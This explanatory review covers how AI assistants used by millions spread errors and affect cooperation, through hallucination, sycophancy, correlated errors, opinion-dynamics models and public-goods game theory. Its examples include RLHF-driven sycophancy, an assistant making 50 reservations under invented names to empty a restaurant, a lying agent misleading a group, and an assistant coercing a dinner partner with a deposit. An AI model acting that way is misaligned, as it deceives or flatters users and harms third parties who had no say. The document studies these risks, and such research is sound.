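# How Widely Used AI Assistants Affect Misinformation, Collective Judgment and Cooperation

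## How an assistant used by millions can affect shared beliefs and cooperation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models to answer questions, write, give advice and carry out tasks when users ask in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, to draft and summarize messages, and to decide what to do. Because a few companies supply the assistants that very many people consult, a mistake or slant in one assistant can reach a large part of a population at once, and so can a correction.

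Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it, such as a wrong polling date that an assistant gives a voter. It is also disinformation if someone spreads it on purpose to deceive or harm, as when a propagandist has an assistant write a thousand fake comments. A separate concern is cooperation, meaning whether people who rely on assistants still reach agreements, keep to shared rules and contribute to things that everyone needs.

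The subject took its current form in April 2024, when Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report by 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research. AI safety researchers had long studied whether a system does what its user wants. Gabriel and colleagues also asked what happens when assistants that each serve their own user well are used throughout a society.

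### How an assistant produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build an assistant in stages. They first collect and clean an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word of a document from the words before it. For example, it learns whether "door" or "chair" is more likely to follow "Someone opened the". To generate text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to help anyone.

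Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good conversations, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the reward model. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding.

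The finished product adds content filters, tools and often a web connection to the model. An assistant with retrieval looks up web pages or documents when it answers, instead of relying only on what the model learned in training. Developers also keep updating the system after release, so the answer to a question can change overnight for everyone who asks it.

### Where false, partial and sycophantic answers come from

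Some false answers originate in pre-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They argue on statistical grounds that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, because a system that could do the first could also be used to do the second. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday.

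Kalai and colleagues use this argument to derive that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as true or false. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

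Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and it does remove some errors, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for much of what remains. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a developer who tunes for high scores ends up with a model that guesses. Human raters can also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which leaves some room for improvement, but it also cites a proof that no language model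 can be free of error on every possible input.

Retrieval helps with facts that the model never learned, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful. Retrieval can also lead to partial answers that mislead by what they leave out, even though each statement is accurate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research that found retrieval systems tend to surface material that fits the view in the question. Someone who asks why a vaccine is dangerous may get different pages from someone who asks whether it is safe. On some topics little reliable material exists, and whoever publishes first can supply most of what a search will find.

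Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or favor their views. The usual explanation is human feedback, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a two-step mechanism. If raters favor answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model is trained to score agreement highly. Training the assistant to maximize that score then makes it agree more often, including with false premises. Sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers that earn the highest rewards.

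In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how strongly raters prefer agreeable answers in three public collections of human ratings. Because agreeing with a user who is right is no fault, they looked separately at claims that called for correction, which much earlier work had not clearly distinguished. Raters chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome, and the margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

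Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer effect at the time of use. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and the questions were written to invite agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real users encounter the problem. Even so, they suggest that human ratings explain less of sycophancy than the usual account implies, and that what an assistant stores about its user deserves more attention.

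### Four routes from one assistant to a society

The most familiar route is the direct answer: a user asks, the assistant replies, and the user believes the reply or passes it on.

An assistant can also draft an email for one person and summarize it for the recipient, which researchers call AI-mediated communication. Gabriel and colleagues note that this drafting and summarizing shapes communication across a whole society and reaches people who never chose to use an assistant.

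An assistant can also affect shared beliefs and cooperation by advising people on their choices. When someone asks whether to apologize to a sister, or how to vote, the consequences of the advice fall partly on the sister or the electorate. A sycophantic reply may please the user and harm someone who had no say in the conversation.

Finally, an assistant can book, buy or negotiate for its user. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and one of the 57 authors, gave an example in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*). A user asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant reserves a table, then makes 50 more reservations under invented names so that the room will be empty. The request was harmless, but fulfilling it this way harms the restaurant and the other diners.

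Gabriel and colleagues had this last kind of system chiefly in mind, since they define an assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user. Their list of dangers covers all four routes, however. They name four risks to the information environment:

- People may become more susceptible to misinformation, because they come to trust an assistant and stop checking what it tells them.
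- Assistants may give biased or partial information to match what a user expects, and so entrench existing views.
- Large volumes of plausible but low-quality text may erode trust in shared knowledge.
- Propagandists may use assistants to aim disinformation at particular individuals.

Only the last of these requires anyone to intend harm. The report discusses cooperation under five headings: inequality, commitment, collective action problems, institutional responsibilities and runaway processes. Alongside the risks, it describes opportunities, such as assistants that help people with opposing views find common ground.

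In 2024 all of this was largely prediction. The chapter on misinformation relies on research into social media, recommendation systems and synthetic images, and notes that scholars disagree about how common online misinformation is and whether it shapes political beliefs. The list is useful as a set of hypotheses, several of which have since become testable.

### Why scale matters

If 1,000 people each answer the same yes-or-no question after consulting a different source, and each source is independently wrong 10% of the time, about 100 people will be wrong. That number will vary by chance but will rarely fall below 70 or exceed 130, so the majority will be right on practically every question. If all 1,000 instead consult one assistant that is also wrong 10% of the time, nearly everyone will be right on nine questions in ten and wrong on the tenth.

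The table follows both groups through 100 questions and adds a more accurate assistant for comparison.

| What the 1,000 people consult | Questions the average person gets wrong | Questions the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources, each wrong 10% of the time | 10 | practically none |
| One assistant, wrong 10% of the time | 10 | 10 |
| One assistant, wrong 2% of the time | 2 | 2 |

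In the last row, every individual has good reason to switch to the better assistant, yet the group's majority verdict becomes less reliable than it was. This can happen even if only some people switch. If 450 of the 1,000 use the assistant and the other 550 keep their separate sources, then about 505 people (the 450 and a tenth of the rest) are wrong on a question where the assistant fails, which is a majority.

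The principle behind the first row is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. It requires that each voter do better than chance and that, in the wording of *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), their errors not be highly correlated. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that the majority of 20 independent advisers, each 90% accurate, is right more than 99.999% of the time. At least two of the 20 dissent in about 61% of cases, so the person asking often sees some disagreement. When advisers share errors, they can all agree and be wrong. Computer scientists call a related danger "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately but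 leave society worse off once they all use it.

Real populations fall somewhere between the two extremes. People read the same newspapers and repeated each other's mistakes long before assistants existed, so their sources were never as independent as those in the example. Assistants also do not give everyone the same reply, because the output varies with wording, chance and stored profiles. Sycophancy in particular produces errors that follow the user's existing opinion, which would tend to reinforce the different opinions people already hold instead of moving everyone in one direction.

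Spreading people across competing assistants may do little to make their judgments more independent, because different assistants can make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that correlation probably comes from how it was measured, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so two cautious forecasters would show correlated errors even if they shared no bias. Spiro also found no sign that the models' errors had spread to the expert forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

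### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

A randomized experiment could assign half of the 1,000 people to separate sources and half to the shared assistant. If both groups averaged 10% wrong over many questions, a researcher who compared only the averages would report no difference. The researcher would find the damage only by checking whether people in each group were wrong on the same questions, and its consequences would appear later, when the group votes or makes a decision.

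Gabriel and colleagues argue in their chapter on cooperation that small controlled experiments alone cannot model how assistants affect a society. They call for continuous measurement at the level of society, including effects on people who do not use assistants. Their chapter on evaluation separates three layers. For misinformation, evaluators could count how often an assistant states something false, test how readily users believe it, and track how far false claims spread as use grows. A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next, since even a rare error may be very persuasive.

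It therefore makes sense to consider each kind of evidence separately. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Randomized experiments can show that the assistant caused a change in belief or behavior, but usually only in a few hundred or thousand people over a short period. In audits, researchers put fixed questions to public assistants and grade the answers, but don't measure how the answers affect readers. Conversation records show what people ask, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Changes in online communities and everyday language are evidence on the right scale, but other changes in the same years could also explain them. Incidents in which a single update altered a great many answers prove that the shared failure in the example can happen, but give little idea of how often it does.

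## Models of how small biases spread through a population

Researchers use mathematical models to study what happens when millions of people read an assistant's output and then influence each other. They write down a rule for how people update their opinions and calculate what opinions the population ends up with.

### A slight slant in edited messages

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI edits what people write before others read it. It builds on a standard model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person holds an opinion between 0 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favor). At every step, each person forms a new opinion by taking a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they perceive among their contacts. The weight on the starting opinion, λ, measures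 the person's stubbornness, and the contacts share the remaining 1 − λ.

The AI changes what people perceive. If a contact's real opinion is x, others see

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and m is the share of the original that survives editing. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, a post that expressed 0.5 comes out at 0.52, and one that expressed 0.9 comes out at 0.88. The effect is the same as giving everyone one extra contact who always holds the opinion ν.

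The population's average opinion is easy to follow under two conditions: everyone is equally stubborn, and nobody has more total influence than anybody else. (Mathematicians call the second condition a "doubly stochastic" influence matrix. A network of friends who influence each other equally satisfies it.) The shape of the network then drops out of the calculation, and the average obeys

new average = λ × starting average + (1 − λ) × (m × current average + (1 − m)ν)

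Opinions settle when the new average equals the current one. Solving for that point gives the result of Tsirtsis and colleagues:

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The one-off bias is (1 − m)(ν − starting average), the amount by which a single round of editing moves the average post.

Suppose λ = 0.3, m = 0.9, ν = 0.7 and the starting average is 0.5. The one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the lasting shift is about 0.038 and the average settles near 0.538. After one step the average is 0.514, because people keep 30% of their original view. They then write posts that start from 0.514, the AI edits those too, and the average rises to 0.523, then to 0.528 a step later. Each step adds 63% of what the previous step added, and the increases total about 0.038.

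The shift depends heavily on stubbornness, λ. The same slight edit produces a shift of 0.095 when λ = 0.1 but only 0.018 when λ = 0.5, which is less than the one-off bias. Amplification occurs only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. The multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, however gentle the editing, and this limit is 2.3 in the worked example.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether amplification also occurs on a realistic network by simulating opinions on part of Twitter, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line f with curves fitted to the edits that Google's open model Gemma 3 12B made to human-written texts. On most topics, these edits leaned in one direction. A random share of users had the model edit everything they posted. On abortion, the edits leaned in favor, and the average opinion became more favorable as the share of users with the model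 grew. When 60% of users had it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were not stubborn and opinion was almost evenly split. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The multiplier of 8.9 is the highest value across many settings. In the simple formula, a multiplier that large would require λ of about 0.1, meaning that people give nine-tenths of the weight to what they see others say. The multiplier is also a ratio, so it can be high because the one-off bias is close to zero. If edits push supporters and opponents in different directions, the two effects nearly cancel in the one-off average, and even a modest long-run shift is a large multiple of that average. The size of the long-run shift is a better guide than the multiplier to how much harm to expect.

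### What happens when the assumptions change

The formula assumes that the AI's slant is constant, and the "lasting" shift persists only while the editing continues. If the editing stopped in the worked example, the extra 0.038 would shrink by 30% at each step, leaving about 0.001 after ten steps, because people in this model always give some weight to their original opinion. Editing can stop in practice, as it did when LinkedIn discontinued its tool for improving posts in 2026, after more than two years of use.

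People may, however, give weight λ to their most recent opinion rather than their original one. The average would then drift all the way to the AI's neutral point of 0.7, because the original opinions would no longer hold it back. The same slight edit could therefore have a small, reversible effect or eventually replace the population's opinion with the AI's, depending on how people remember their past views.

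The basic model also leaves out competing sources. Suppose people in the example shift 30% of their attention from their contacts to a newspaper that stays at 0.5. The shift in the average falls from 0.038 to about 0.013, which is below the one-off bias. If the newspaper's staff use the same AI to edit their copy, much of this reduction disappears. Two assistants with the same number of users and opposite slants, one pulling toward 0.7 and the other toward 0.3, would leave the average where it was. That balance is hard to count on, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five different families leaned in largely similar directions.

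Finally, adopters in the model accept every edit, and readers take the edited post at face value. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure stubbornness or readers' reactions among real users, and they call for a large study on a live platform. Until then, the model is most useful for identifying what to measure. It shows that a slant too small to notice in any single post can add up, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in a real population.

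### When shared errors outweigh better answers

A slant that reaches everyone is a special case of correlated errors, which are mistakes that many people make in the same direction. In the earlier example, 1,000 people either used fully separate sources or all relied on one assistant. But many people rely on an assistant for part of a judgment and on their own knowledge for the rest.

Suppose that N people each estimate some quantity, such as next year's inflation. Their errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of all the errors is made up of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² turns the sum into an average:

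variance of the average = σ²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

The first term shrinks toward zero as more people join, while the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the expression in brackets is 0.1009, about the same as for ten independent people. It would still be about the same for a million people with that correlation.

Modest reliance on a shared source is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors. Suppose each of 1,000 people gives 25% of the weight to an assistant's estimate and 75% to their own. The assistant is exactly as accurate as a typical person and gives everyone the same answer. Each person's error variance falls to 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625 of what it was, so everyone benefits from asking. But the 0.0625 comes from the assistant's error, which everyone shares, so the correlation is 0.0625 / 0.625 = 0.1. The average of all 1,000 estimates now has 63 times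 its previous variance, and its typical error is about eight times as large.

Better individual accuracy can make up for this. If people's errors were independent before, the group's average improves only if the new individual variance is less than the old one divided by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The table shows what that requires when ρ = 0.1.

| Judgments averaged | Equivalent number of independent judgments | How much smaller each person's typical error must be to break even |
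|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 90% |

A five-person committee can therefore gain from a shared assistant that is only moderately better than its members, while a large electorate or market would need a far better one. The required improvement is smaller if people's errors were already correlated, as they usually are. If the correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.1 among 1,000 people, a 29% reduction in their typical error is enough to offset the increase. Where nobody combines the judgments, as when patients each decide about their own treatment, accuracy matters more to the average patient than correlation does.

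Consulting several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. That figure is probably inflated, but at that correlation, asking all three is equivalent to getting 1.2 independent opinions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities on prediction-market questions. Forecasters grade such answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. On 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, the plain average of all 15 models' answers scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

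A weighted combination that Douven fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (rank correlation 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy. The combination beat the plain average on only about half of the questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them. Still, the pattern of weights fits the formula, which implies that an inaccurate model can be useful if its errors differ from the others'.

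### When the AI learns from the people it influences

In the models described so far, the AI's slant does not depend on what people think. But some of the text and ratings used to train real assistants come from people who have already consulted one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models how this feedback loop could entrench a false belief.

In this model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person takes a fresh, noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines the estimates its users report. The AI multiplies each user's stated certainty by a fraction a, and users multiply the AI's by a fraction b. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report more certainty than they should, and get that excess certainty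 back from the AI at the next step.

With one AI and N − 1 people, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the echoed certainty by (N − 1)ab. If this product is below 1, the echoes fade, new measurements outweigh them, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. The group then becomes certain of whatever value its early measurements happened to favor, and Qiu and colleagues prove that this value is wrong with probability 1. With 100 people, it is enough for a and b both to exceed 0.1 for this lock-in to occur.

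Taken literally, the condition implies that if an assistant with 100 million users adds up their certainty, almost any amount of trust would be enough for lock-in. If it averages their certainty instead, a becomes 1/(N − 1), the size of the population cancels out, and lock-in requires b to be greater than 1, which means people would have to count the AI's claims at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and AI capabilities that do not come from users also work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

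Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at the three switches to a new model version for which they had data. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. A narrower range of topics does not show that users hold false beliefs, and a new version may attract different uses. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

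How quickly developers retrain an assistant can also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a large and a small group whose members mostly listen to their own group. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and then learns only from other people and from an AI that blends everyone's current beliefs. The majority's evidence already counts for too much, and an AI that updates quickly feeds that imbalance back to everyone. Some ways of weighting the training data improve learning across the whole range of plausible societies if the AI updates below a certain speed, but practically none do above it.

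In the same model, separate AIs that are each trained on the group that knows a topic first-hand always lead to better beliefs than having no AI. Replacing them with one general system makes beliefs about at least one topic worse. Both findings depend partly on the model's assumptions that the truth never changes, no new evidence arrives, and each specialized AI learns only from informed people. A slow AI therefore cannot go out of date in the model, whereas a real assistant that updated slowly would give outdated answers about an election or an epidemic.

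### Knowledge collapse

Another worry is that people will stop producing the knowledge that assistants depend on. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarizes the economist Andrew Peterson's work on "the problem of knowledge collapse", which argues that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. The same review describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI that becomes less beneficial as more people use it. In that model, welfare can fall below its level before AI.

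Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a more extreme possibility. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances, and that each makes the other more valuable. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds and shares work and how much risk they can bear. Studying teaches both at once, and the general knowledge can benefit everyone else. Even without AI, people study less than would be best for society because they do not take that wider benefit into account.

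Now an AI agent offers each investor a portfolio that suits them. Their decisions improve at once, so they have less reason to study and add less to the general knowledge that all investors share. As that knowledge shrinks, studying becomes less rewarding, so they study even less. If people cut back their effort sharply and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still receives high-quality personal advice. Welfare first rises and then falls as the AI's accuracy increases. Better tools for pooling what people have learned always help.

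When errors are correlated, a sufficiently accurate assistant can make up for the loss of independence, but in the knowledge-collapse model, accuracy causes the damage. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper on this model, describes its policy conclusions as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

Such drastic measures make sense only if the model's conditions hold. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse requires effort to be highly elastic, meaning that people largely stop learning once an AI meets their immediate needs, and that summaries of the work often omit this condition. The basic model also assumes that new general knowledge comes only from people. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let the AI generate its own data. Knowledge then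 no longer vanishes completely, but the low-knowledge outcome remains possible unless the AI's data can fully replace human effort. The argument for drastic measures therefore weakens as AI becomes able to discover more for itself.

### Populations of language models

Equations reduce a discussion to an average of numbers, so some researchers use language models instead, giving each one a character and an opinion and having them argue in ordinary language. Qiu and colleagues did this with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had been given all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale.

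In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how one liar affects a group of five agents. They wrote 120 short stories in which characters move an object. Each agent knew only what its own character had seen, but together the five knew enough to work out where the object ended up. The agents shared their accounts, discussed them for three rounds and voted. Yan and colleagues ran every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, once with five honest agents and once with one of the five lying, and counted only the votes of the other four.

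Honest groups reached a correct majority in 72.5% of runs, compared with 14.2% for groups with a deceiver. In about half of the failures with a deceiver, a majority chose the false location, and the rest ended without agreement. In another test, with GPT-5.5, the deceiver gave its false account and then left before the discussion. The rate of correct majorities was still 47 percentage points lower than when the same agent left without giving any account, because honest agents kept repeating the false account.

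The test was hard because the deceiver was always one of only two agents that had seen the object's final move, so the others had to choose between two witnesses. They endorsed the false account far more often than the true one. The models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The result is a warning for anyone who uses groups of AI agents to check facts, but Yan and colleagues caution against applying it directly to human groups.

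In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) used three small open models to run groups of 25 agents that discussed contested questions for ten rounds. They also ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier replies. The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, which suggests that discussion makes such agents more alike. But the solo agents also lost 44% of their variety on average, so researchers who studied only the groups would have wrongly attributed the whole loss to discussion.

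The choice of model can also determine how much a group's opinions converge. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) ran the same debate about subsidies for electric cars with six models. Every group of ten agents began with a spread of opinion of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. After 20 rounds, the spread was 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model from the same company. When the agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly without discussion, the spread rose to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. The models ranked similarly on a second topic, so these differences are probably stable traits of the models.

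Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played both the people and their AI adviser. An adviser that took sides had more influence when it knew the user's profile, and a neutral adviser had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider used three models to reduce the risk of relying on one, and they present the findings as hypotheses. Only experiments with people can show whether the findings apply to human discussion or just to the models that imitated it.

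In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) show that results from a single model can be misleading. They placed 100 agents on identical networks, half strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing that a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. On networks with plenty of contact between the two camps, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B soon moved toward agreement. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B stayed split almost exactly in half for all 100 rounds on every network. A researcher who used only one of these models would have concluded either that contact between opposing camps changes minds (Llama) or that it makes no difference (Gemma).

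## Game theory of a society in which everyone has a loyal assistant

Assistants could weaken cooperation even if they never stated anything false or changed anyone's opinions. Gabriel and colleagues argue in their chapter on cooperation that this can happen when each assistant does its best for its own user. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains how this can happen.

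### The public goods game

Four neighbors each have 10 units of money and decide separately whether to pay it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the money by 1.6, and all four share the result equally. Each neighbor ends with 16 if all four contribute and keeps 10 if nobody does. If three contribute, the fund grows from 30 to 48 and pays everyone 12, so the contributors end with 12 and the fourth neighbor ends with 22. Game theorists call contributing "cooperating" and keeping the money "defecting".

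Suppose one neighbor asks an assistant what to do, and the assistant considers only how much its user will end up with.

| Other neighbors who contribute | User's final amount after contributing | User's final amount after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

Defecting leaves the user 6 units better off in every row, because each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor. The assistant can therefore recommend defecting without predicting what the others will do. If the other three neighbors have equally loyal assistants, they get the same advice, and if all four follow it, each ends with 10 instead of the 16 they would have had if everyone had contributed. One user can't fix this by ignoring the advice, because a lone contributor ends with 4.

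Hintze and Adami (2012) show in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* that this conflict exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. If the multiplier is below 1, the group loses money by contributing, and if it is above the number of players, each player gets back more than they contribute.

The problem is much older than AI, but assistants may make it easier to act selfishly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Anyone could have done this by telephone, but few people would take the trouble. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that many institutions rely on this kind of friction.

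The game proves that good individual advice can produce a bad collective result, but it does not measure how often real assistants cause one. Experiments with groups of AI agents do not show how often this happens either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

### What changes the advice

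The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which may be false: the assistant acts only in its user's interest, the game is played only once, and reputation and rules have no effect.

Commercial assistants come fairly close to the first one. *Position* (2026) argues that developers tune them to satisfy individual users and rarely make collective outcomes a main objective. But their loyalty is imperfect. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) observes that an AI system inherits goals from several sources, and that some of these goals contradict each other. Many users also care about their neighbors, and an assistant that served such users well would take this into account.

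Whether an assistant should recommend contributing depends on how much weight it gives to other people's gains. Each unit contributed leaves the user 0.6 worse off and gives the other three neighbors 1.2 in total. If the assistant counts a neighbor's gain at a fraction w of its user's own, it should recommend contributing when 1.2w is greater than 0.6, which means w must exceed one half. In a group of 1,000 with the same multiplier, w must exceed about 0.62. An assistant that gave other people a weight of 0.1 would still recommend defecting.

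Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for a purely loyal assistant. Suppose that after each month's game, the neighbors play again the next month with probability p. Everyone contributes until someone defects, and after that nobody contributes. A defector gains 6 this month (22 instead of 16) and loses 6 in every later month (10 instead of 16). The expected number of later months is p/(1 − p), so contributing is at least as good as defecting when p is one half or more.

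Cooperation breaks down when everyone knows which month is the last. In that month there is no future cooperation to protect, so every loyal assistant recommends defecting. Cooperating in the month before therefore protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) describes how cooperation can survive a known end if the experience of cooperating makes defection less attractive to the players.

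Shared rules work more directly. A fine of more than 6 for defecting would lead every loyal assistant to recommend cooperating. Developers could also build a rule into the assistants, but they would then face their own dilemma, because a company that drops the rule can offer its users better results. Gabriel and colleagues therefore call for a regulator or an industry agreement, with penalties for violations. They also doubt that anyone can write rules in advance for every case, such as whether to buy a ticket for a fireworks show that is visible from the street.

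Reputation works only if people know who defected. Because users can create and discard AI agents easily, Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier that others can recognize.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated what happens when users can choose how selfish their assistants are. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for 20-round games, with instructions either to be selfish or to favor the group. The 512 simulated users then tended to copy the model and instructions of peers who earned more. In four-player public goods games, 40% of users ended up with instructions to favor the group, and total earnings were 65% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In 64-player games, 11% of users ended up with those instructions, and total earnings were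 4% of the way.

Part of that collapse comes from the study's design. The multiplier was 2 at both group sizes, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. The players were also anonymous and could not communicate. Selfish instructions did not always lead to defection. Groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result. Willis and colleagues present their findings as a sign of risk and of differences between models, not as a forecast.

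### Commitment and coercion

In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If neither does, they crash and each loses 10. Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in plain view of the other. The second driver can now only choose between losing 1 and losing 10, and so has to swerve. This works only for the driver who does it first, because if the second driver also throws out the wheel, neither can swerve and they crash.

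Assistants could make such moves in everyday life. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, Rita likes Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and both have asked their assistants to arrange dinner. Suppose Rita's assistant pays a nonrefundable deposit at a sushi restaurant before Robert's can suggest pizza. Robert can now eat sushi or dine alone. The commitment coerces him in the sense that it leaves him with fewer options, without persuading him of anything.

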